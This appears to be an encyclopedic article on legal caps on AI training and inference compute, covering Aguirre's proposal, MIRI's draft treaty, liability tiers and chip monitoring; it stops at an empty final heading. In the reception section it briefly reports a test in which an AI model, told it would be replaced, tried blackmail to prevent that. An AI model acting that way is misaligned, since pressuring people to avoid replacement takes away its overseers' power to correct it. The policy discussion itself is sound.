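# Hard caps on training and inference compute as a way to prevent autonomous general AI

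## Compute, caps and the objection about rivals

Compute caps are proposed legal limits on the computation used to build or run an artificial intelligence system. A training cap would limit the total computation used to make a model, and an inference cap would limit the computation per second a system may use when it runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) made the best-known proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, with limits of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running. He and others who favour caps want to stop companies and governments from building AI that can act on its own, in almost any field, at or above the level of human experts. They also think caps can answer the common argument for building such AI that less careful people will otherwise build it first.

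### Training, inference and the units of compute

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the search for good weights. A computer runs the network on an example, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained network on a new input to produce an output.

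Training needs far more hardware than inference does. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) says that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run the same model afterwards. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that restricting training would be much easier for governments than restricting use.

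Training and inference both consist almost entirely of adding and multiplying, so the same unit can measure both. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers at some stated precision. FLOP measures total computation and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Aguirre estimates that models of the GPT, Claude and Gemini series took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train as of early 2025. He adds that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to match that.

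Because such numbers are hard to picture, analysts often convert them into chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and an H100-equivalent is that much computing speed from any hardware. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, the Colossus 1 data centre reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. That is roughly 10^20 FLOP/s at full speed. In practice, chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed as typical for large training runs. At 40 per cent, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

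The conversion depends partly on numerical precision. Aguirre counts 16-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, since the leading laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit therefore roughly doubles each chip's FLOP/s figure but leaves the ratio between two chips much the same. A legal limit stated as a number of operations has to specify their precision too.

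### Why compute serves as a proxy for ability

Proposals to cap AI focus on compute because, for years, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Developers have acted on this pattern, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

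Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the improvement compute explains. They calculated the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared it with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, so a model scoring 50 per cent would, other things equal, rise to about 69 per cent. Over the same period, the top-scoring model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

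Across the whole sample, though, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation. Differences between companies, and between models from the same company, explained most of the rest. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute therefore knows a good deal about whether it can compete with the leaders, but much less about how two smaller models compare. Older studies cited in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) are consistent with this. Owen found benchmark scores "moderately predictable" from compute, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a steadier relation within particular families of models. All these findings concern test questions, which are only indirect evidence of whether a system can act alone. The compute needed for a given score also falls each year as methods and data improve, a trend called algorithmic progress.

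Even after training, a model often does better on a hard problem if it computes for longer before answering, trying several approaches and checking them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this practice had become widespread among developers by early 2026. It is one reason some proposals limit inference compute as well as training compute.

### Caps, licensing thresholds and reporting thresholds

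*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which somebody could violate an agreement. More broadly, the term covers rules of very different severity, depending on what happens to a developer who exceeds the threshold.

A cap makes any training or inference above it illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets a training cap at 10^24 FLOP. Above a licensing threshold, developers need permission to proceed. The draft sets this threshold at 10^22 FLOP, with official monitoring of every run between the two numbers. A reporting threshold is milder still. Aguirre would have developers tell a regulator how much compute they used for any model above 10^25 FLOP, but that requirement alone would not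 stop them from building it.

These figures show that "compute threshold" can refer to very different limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their treaty would ban training another model like it, but Aguirre's rule would not even require its makers to file a report.

### Autonomous general AI and superintelligence

Caps are supposed to prevent what is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no settled meaning. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. He himself reinterprets the initials as three separate properties.

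A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions with real consequences, without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it able to. Strong generality means the system can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't deliberately trained for, and has a real ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, at a broad range of tasks.

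Many AI systems have some combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, performs at expert level in one narrow field. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre rates it below expert level and does not count it as autonomous. He lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play different games at a very high level, as both general and intelligent, though its generality extends only to games. In March 2025 he wrote that the combination of all three was still unique to humans, with autonomy lagging in machines. That judgement dated quickly, because within a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers had made substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks more reliably and with less oversight.

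Autonomous general AI is AI with high autonomy, broad generality and at least expert-level ability. Aguirre sometimes reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks as well as the top experts in each, which no single person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, enough to outperform large groups of experts working together. Aguirre asks readers to imagine it, at a minimum, as a great many AGIs, each better than the best human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

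The gap between the two matters for policy because advocates of caps draw the line in different places. Aguirre aims his caps chiefly at superintelligence. Below the caps, a developer could still build autonomous general AI once a national authority had approved its safety plan, but would face heavy legal liability for any harm. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress earlier, before anyone has a system that could automate AI research and so speed up the development of its successors.

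### The objection about rivals

Suppose a developer decides that autonomous general AI is too dangerous to build and stops, but its competitors carry on. The dangerous system still arrives, perhaps a few months later, under the control of the people who worried least about it. On this reasoning, the careful developer does more good by staying in the race and trying to win. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part, saying he believes the race would go on without him.

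Governments can reason in the same way. Aguirre expects any proposal for restraint to meet the objection "if we're stopped, they are going to rush ahead", where "they" means China to an American, the United States to a Chinese official, and both to a European or an Indian. Barnett agrees that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

The argument about rivals is that somebody will build autonomous general AI whatever careful developers do, and that the world will fare better if careful developers build it first. Anyone who considers themselves more careful than their rivals can make this argument, and most developers do consider themselves more careful. As a result, people who all fear autonomous general AI can end up working to build it.

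Supporters of caps largely accept the prediction for a country that stops alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next contender would arrive in perhaps a couple of years. Some supporters instead dispute the comparison. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, so building one first would bring no lasting power. That argument persuades only those who share his pessimism about control.

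If a cap holds back everyone, a developer who stops need not expect to hand the lead to somebody worse. Someone who believes that AI would be safe in good hands can still accept a cap if they would rather nobody build it than risk a race. Somebody would have to compel those who would rather win than see everyone stop, because reassurance about their rivals gives them no reason to hold back.

### The reply in five premises

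Spelled out, the claim that compute caps defeat the objection depends on five premises. The sections that follow test them.

1. Developers and inspectors can count the relevant computation. Aguirre holds that compute is easy to quantify and audit once good rules exist. The rules must settle what goes into the total: the main training run obviously, but perhaps also later rounds of training, and the work of any other model that generated the training data.

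2. A model that stays under the training cap stays below the dangerous level. The law would count operations, while the danger comes from what the model can do, so somebody has to pick a number that keeps the one a safe guide to the other. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities, and they choose a low cap for that reason. The right number also falls with algorithmic progress, which is why Barnett would restrict some AI research as well.

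3. The inference cap limits what permitted models can do in bulk. A company can copy a finished model at almost no cost, then run a great many copies side by side or drive a few of them very fast. Without some limit here, legal models working together might amount to the very thing that the training cap was there to prevent.

4. Governments can verify compliance and enforce it. Supporters rest this on the hardware. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into keeping declared data centres within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to such places, and finding the chips that somebody has already hidden.

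5. Rivals would accept the limit, or others could hold them to it. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow those two, with sanctions for states that refuse. If this premise fails, the objection survives however well the other four hold up, because a cap that binds only the willing is a unilateral pause under another name.

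## The caps in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre's caps are one part of a four-part plan. Developers would count and report the compute they use, governments would cap it, courts would hold the makers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm, and regulators would apply safety rules that tighten as systems become more capable. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A notice in *Keep the Future Human* describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with but separate from the institute's official position.

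### The numbers

The plan begins with accounting, because a cap on compute can't be enforced unless compute is measured. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to define how developers should add up the computation behind a model. He would add a reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s for running models to the one of 10^25 FLOP for training. At first, developers would only have to provide documented estimates every three months. Later, each output would have to carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

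The caps are a hundred times higher than the reporting thresholds, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running. The training total includes computation by any other model that supplied training data. Aguirre would exempt smaller models from the strictest form of liability. He sets the cutoff for this exemption above the reporting thresholds and at least ten times below the caps.

| Rule | Training (FLOP) | Running (FLOP/s) | H100 chips at full speed |
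|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 10^25 | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Highest possible line for the small-model exemption | 10^26 | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Cap | 10^27 | 10^20 | 100,000 |

In every row, the cluster in the last column would take about 116 days to reach the training total at full speed, or about 290 days at a more typical 40 per cent.

### Where the numbers came from

Aguirre says he chose 10^27 because it was more compute than had been used to train any AI system by early 2025. He adds that a higher or lower number might make sense once people better understand how ability grows with compute, so the figure is not an estimate of where danger begins. Setting the cap above every existing model has a practical advantage, because nobody has to withdraw one. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre argues that once a company has built a system at great expense, the pressure to use it is enormous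 and withdrawing it is very hard.

That advantage was bound to be brief, because he estimated that leading models had already used up to 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, developers would reach the cap in about 17 months. The training run for Grok 4 has since used half of the compute the cap allows.

Earlier versions used lower figures. In February 2024, Aguirre left the limits open, as N and M, and used 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for inference as an illustration. His example in September 2024 raised the training figure to 10^26 FLOP and kept the inference figure the same. The March 2025 version raised the training cap to 10^27 FLOP and the inference cap to 10^20 FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* still gave those two figures in mid-2026.

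Aguirre's estimates of the computation needed to match human speed suggest why he raised the inference cap. He estimates that the original GPT-4 needed roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to write about as fast as a person thinks, so the old cap let a model of that kind run at most a few times faster than a human. Then developers released reasoning models, which compute for a long time before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that competent people solve in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To keep pace with those people, o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is exactly the new cap. If he arrived at the cap this way, he fitted it to the system that used the most computation at the time, and a model that needs much less computation could run under it at thousands of times human speed.

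He narrowed the purpose of the caps as he raised them. In 2024 he proposed compute limits as the way to stop any general-purpose AI that surpassed human experts, which is roughly what he now calls full AGI. By March 2025 he was relying on them mainly to stop superintelligence.

### What the caps are meant to stop

Aguirre divides AI development into what governments must prohibit and what they must manage. A prohibition needs as precise a definition as possible and practical ways to verify and enforce it. It also needs to be international, since a developer can usually avoid a local ban by moving. He would mainly prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors faster than people can follow. Officials from rival countries would have much less room to argue about whether a system's training took more than 10^27 operations than about whether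 the system counts as superintelligent.

He believes the two caps together can probably prevent such a runaway, though they might let through some powerful and dangerous systems. He is less confident that they can prevent AGI, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Unless a compute limit is "quite low", he thinks it is unlikely to prevent AGI strong enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm, and a limit above every existing model is not low. In a caption he also credits the caps with helping to avoid full AGI, but in his main argument he relies on liability and licensing for that.

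Aguirre took the same position in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He called compute caps a blunt instrument, useful mostly as a backstop if safety standards and liability fail. He still wanted that backstop to be firm, because some people expect superintelligence to bring them vast wealth and power and will keep racing towards it. He expected algorithms to become more efficient, but found it hard to imagine arbitrarily powerful AI without far more compute. The case for the caps as a barrier to superintelligence depends heavily on this informed guess.

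This division of labour limits how far the caps can answer the argument about rivals. The caps were attractive because the same limit could apply to everyone, but below them, national courts and regulators would be responsible for restraining autonomous general AI. An American company facing heavy liability at home could still argue that a foreign competitor faced none. Aguirre wants international agreements to spread the safety rules too, but those rules depend on judgements about ability and risk, which are much harder to compare across borders than a count of operations.

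Aguirre argues that countries would give up little by accepting the caps, because most of what people want from AI doesn't need superintelligence. Training AlphaFold, the protein program, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. On his figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, AlphaFold is about five million times below the training cap. He favours systems that people can reliably control, which he calls Tool AI, and expects them to support a very large industry. He concedes that some cures would come later than they might with superintelligence. He still thinks it's better to wait, because people can always decide to build superintelligence later, but they may not be able to undo a disaster.

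### Liability and safe harbours

Under fault-based liability in the United States, someone injured by a product generally has to show that the company was at fault. Strict liability removes that requirement, and courts already apply it to activities such as handling explosives or keeping wild animals. Aguirre would extend it to anyone who creates or operates an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. He would also make liability joint and several, so everyone responsible for the harm is liable and they have to settle among themselves who pays what.

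He has two reasons for going beyond the ordinary rules. Many companies may contribute to one AI system whose workings nobody understands, which makes fault hard to trace. Lawsuits also take years, and the fines may mean little to a very large firm. He therefore wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

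A developer could avoid strict liability by qualifying for a safe harbour, a condition under which the ordinary rules apply again. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* list five, and one is enough:

- The model falls below the compute line for smaller models.
- The system is weak, performing below expert level at its intended tasks.
- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
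- The system is passive, with very little ability to take actions or complete long tasks without a person directly involved, even after modest modification.
- The developer can show that the system is safe, secure and controllable, by proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

To claim a safe harbour, developers would usually need an agency or an accredited auditor to approve a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For the compute exemption, credible estimates of training compute and maximum running speed would be enough. Aguirre hopes the exemptions will steer companies towards safer designs without officials having to prescribe them. A company could still build a general, autonomous, expert-level system, but its leaders would take a large personal risk.

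Speed is the main attraction of this approach. Legislators could clarify liability before anyone had written detailed technical standards, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Aguirre expects, and hopes, that most companies would then put off full AGI until they could make it controllable. But he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks to the public. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The threat of being sued also does least to deter developers who are confident in their own safety work, and they are the ones most drawn to the argument that they should build AGI before somebody careless does.

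### The safety tiers

The last part of the plan is a licensing system for risks that liability can't handle. It sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, by how many of Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
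| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
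| RT-4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

RT-4 systems would stay prohibited unless an international agreement lifted the cap. Models whose weights anyone can download would still have to meet the safety criteria, and regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. Aguirre would also move some unusually risky systems up a tier, such as an AI with expert knowledge of virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

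Two invented cases show what these rules would require of systems under both caps. Suppose a company wants to train an office agent with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and run it at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half of each cap. The agent can work for days without supervision and matches experts in most professions. It is therefore strong in all three properties and falls in RT-3. A national authority would have to approve the company's safety plan before training started. Before release, the company would need a safety case that guaranteed bounded risk, along with the other protections in the table. The agent is too large for the compute exemption and is not weak, narrow or passive, so strict liability would apply unless the company could show that the agent was safe, secure and controllable.

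The regulator has to know a system's tier before training begins, but nobody can test its abilities until training has at least partly finished. Aguirre stresses that general-purpose systems acquire abilities that their makers neither intended nor predicted, so a company could register a system as RT-2 in good faith and end up with an RT-3 one.

Suppose another company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a scientific adviser, which answers questions in medicine and chemistry at expert level but takes no actions. It is strong in generality and intelligence and falls in RT-2. The company would register it before training, then obtain an approved safety case and independent audits before release. The company might also claim the safe harbour for passive systems. But Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that somebody could easily make autonomous, and he admits that very general and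 capable AI may be hard to keep passive. If a programmer could turn the adviser into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and a program that repeatedly prompts it, the adviser would belong in RT-3 and lose its safe harbour.

The tiers and the safe harbours also do not match for smaller models. If better methods let a company build the same office agent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and run it at 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the agent would still need RT-3 approval, because its abilities would be unchanged. But it could qualify for the compute exemption and escape strict liability, if regulators had set the exemption's threshold as high as Aguirre allows. Algorithmic progress would therefore weaken the liability rules as well as the caps, and regulation would depend more on licensing.

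### From a request to an international agency

*Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments might introduce the caps in four stages. First, the US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. American officials urge other countries to do the same and warn that the United States may lift its pause if they refuse.

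Within about a year, the United States would require companies operating there to register any training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP. It would also regulate the makers of AI chips. Chips in a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote party to continue computing. That party would receive data on how the owner was using the chips, and American regulators would receive the totals.

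Next, the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Export controls would keep the best hardware from countries that stayed out, and members could receive technical help managing their AI systems.

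In the final stage, chips would report directly to the agency as well as to their original overseers. The agency would set the limits in discussion with member states, and they would be legally binding in each country. It could later lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if people found a way to guarantee safety.

In this example, the cap becomes binding law only at the end. The pause begins as a request, and in the September 2024 version Aguirre acknowledged that there might be no clear way to enforce it, though he expected most companies to comply, even if they complained. This order makes sense for a government worried about rivals, because the United States could build its monitoring system while giving up only training runs larger than any in history, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to join. But the warning would not deter Chinese leaders who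 thought they could win the race and control the result, and the pause would then end.

Aguirre doesn't claim to have solved that problem. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he accepted that the plan fails if only one of the two governments comes to see superintelligence as uncontrollable. He described the situation in July 2025 as even worse, because both sides believed they could control it and gain enormous power. He said his first task was to change their minds.

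### The drawbacks Aguirre concedes

Aguirre grants that compute caps are far from a complete system of AI governance, and he expects them to become harder to maintain over about a decade, partly because chips keep improving. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued for ten years, a cluster at the inference cap would cost about one thirty-fifth as much, and many more organisations could afford one. Inspectors would have to watch more and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps consumer hardware.

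His earlier inference limit of 10^16 FLOP/s made the consumer problem more urgent. In 2024, a top graphics card for home computers ran at about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of that limit, and he calculated that such cards might reach it in a decade or so. On the same trend, they would take about 35 years to reach the present cap of 10^20. The higher cap protects ordinary users for longer, but it also allows AI systems to run with 10,000 times as much computing power.

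Better algorithms are a more immediate threat to the caps. The same study found that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this held for the most capable AI, Aguirre writes, a compute limit would not stay useful for long. Five years of such progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of nearly 100. To keep blocking the same systems, the agency would have to lower the training cap from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP, which is today's reporting threshold. By then companies would own many models above the new cap, and some would have to withdraw products, which the original cap does not require. Aguirre also allows that compute might become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

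In his 2024 versions, he also noted that developers could connect many permitted networks into a system with the powers that the caps were supposed to prevent. He thought such a system would probably be easier to manage than one giant network if its designers made sure people could understand and monitor it. The 2025 version partly addresses the problem by applying the inference limit to a whole system of connected networks and software, rather than to a single network as the earlier versions did.

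He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and admits that within a country the scheme would look much like nationalising computation. He answers that only large clusters would need monitoring, that regulators would see how much computation was done but not the data or the models, and that outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. He would also rather governments control computing power than merge with the leading AI companies and control the most powerful AI themselves. This reply is unlikely to satisfy people who distrust the government more than they fear AI, because officials could use the system that enforces the cap to shut down a data centre by withholding permission.

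### Reception and later demands

Endorsements of the essay are easier to find than independent reviews of its numbers. The website for *Keep the Future Human* carries praise from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Jaron Lanier and from Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress. Some of the most direct questioning came from Greenberg, who asked in his interview whether more powerful AI might be easier to control because it could better anticipate what people want. Aguirre agreed that it might understand people better, but saw less reason to think it would care about their wishes. He pointed to a test in which an Anthropic model, told that its developers planned to replace it, eventually tried blackmail to stop them. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers.

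The Future of Life Institute has since campaigned for a ban without specifying a compute limit. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Aguirre argued that the race towards AI designed to replace people conflicted with public opinion. A statement without a compute figure is easier for such a varied group to sign, but a government that wanted to enact the ban would still have to decide what to measure.

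The institute's requests to governments in 2026 have included some of what a cap would need. In its recommendations for that year's AI summit in India, the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for measures to help countries audit and govern the AI systems used within their borders. At the United Nations, it is seeking a new international agency to govern AI, the kind of body that Aguirre would put in charge of the cap.

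## Other proposed caps and the thresholds already in law

Aguirre set his training cap above the compute used to train any model that existed in early 2025. Other advocates have proposed caps ranging from the same level to a thousand times lower, some of them below the compute used to train models already on the market. Legislators have also put compute thresholds into law, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

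### Treaty drafts and plans since 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), was one of the first complete treaty texts. It would have states prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The prohibition is unusually wide because it covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which had been on sale for eight months by then, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so every state that signed would have had to withdraw it. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute.

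Miotti and colleagues later published *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, list its caps as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for processing speed, with licences required from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, uses the same licensing thresholds in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief would have regulators forbid certain abilities at any scale, including superintelligence and the ability to improve other AI, but it sets no upper limit on training compute.

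By the survey's figures, the speed limit is stricter than the training cap. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s is as fast as 10,000 H100 chips, and at 40 per cent of its peak it would need nearly eight years to perform 10^27 operations. If the limit applies to training clusters, a year-long run could reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt training above some limit. They prefer a compute limit to tests of dangerous abilities because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, but the original paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.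 Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so he may well have intended the stricter reading.

### Why MIRI would cap training below existing models

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 returned to the 2023 figure of 10^24 FLOP, although many more models had exceeded it by then. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had done so by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest account of their reasoning on the threshold.

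MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much compute they use. But developers only find out what a system can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain it, and no one can calculate how much compute a dangerous ability requires. Researchers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict, from a model's training compute, how well it will predict unfamiliar text. To set a safe limit with these formulas, someone would have to show how well a model must predict text before it can, for example, automate AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and the quality of training data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks reliable forecasts might become possible if a halt stopped those improvements.

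Since nobody knows how much compute would make AI dangerous, MIRI asks which mistake would be worse. A cap that is too low deprives people of useful AI, while one that is too high could let somebody build a system beyond human control. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. How persuasive this is depends on how likely disaster seems. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, but someone who puts the chance far lower could reasonably object to the lost benefits.

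Developers have already trained models with 500 times more compute than MIRI would allow, and no catastrophe followed. MIRI agreed in late 2025 that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had also announced plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

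MIRI also chose a low number because algorithms are improving. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and it assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI published its draft. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B each took less than that, so by the time the cap applied, developers could probably build equivalents of some 2025 models that had exceeded it while staying under the cap themselves.

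Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not halt progress by itself. MIRI's draft restricts some AI research for this reason.

The draft's monitoring threshold is 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors would check that each run above the threshold used only permitted methods. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough even with better methods developed illegally afterwards.

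Low thresholds are also harder to enforce. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run, but it gives this little weight. One reader of its post thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours on a single H100. No government could realistically police that, and the reader concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on doing so.

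### Existing models and exemptions

MIRI's draft would let people keep using models built before the agreement, however much compute their training took. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so governments could not recall every copy, but they could still try to prevent major upgrades. The draft therefore sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

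This arrangement favours whoever has the largest models when the agreement begins, because they could keep them while nobody else could train a new model on the same scale. Each year of delay also adds more capable models to the exempt group. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous model already exists, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and expect such controls to be more invasive.

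The draft's technical body could also authorise training runs above the cap for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, under supervision and subject to a veto by the United States or China. Many specialised systems would not need an exception. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the threshold for monitoring.

### Precedents for numerical limits

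Scher and colleagues note that arms-control treaties often use numbers because numbers leave less room for disputes about wording. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The limit made it somewhat harder to develop larger warheads.

Some past treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These treaties went further in one respect than MIRI's draft, which would not make anyone delete an existing model.

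Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that governments can adopt a measure like this, but not that it would work for AI. The main weakness of the comparison with nuclear tests is that a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was in 1974, whereas each year developers can get more capability from the same 10^24 FLOP.

### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

MIRI intends its cap to halt progress in general-purpose AI, so the cap has to be below the compute used for the largest existing models, while Aguirre intends his only as a backstop against superintelligence.

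The two caps would also affect very different numbers of organizations. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion at the same price per operation. Only a few companies and governments could spend that much on one model. A great many companies and universities could afford a million-dollar run, and inspectors enforcing the lower cap would have to be confident that none of them was exceeding it.

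MIRI's cap would better address the argument about rivals, because it would end competition over large new training runs much sooner. But it would require more of the leading countries, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead.

Purpose doesn't explain the whole difference. *A Narrow Path* also aims to prevent superintelligence, yet its training cap is the same as Aguirre's in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey. The related ControlAI brief relies heavily on banning particular abilities. To enforce those bans, regulators would have to decide whether a system surpassed human intelligence, the sort of judgement a compute cap is supposed to avoid.

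### Changing the number and lifting the cap

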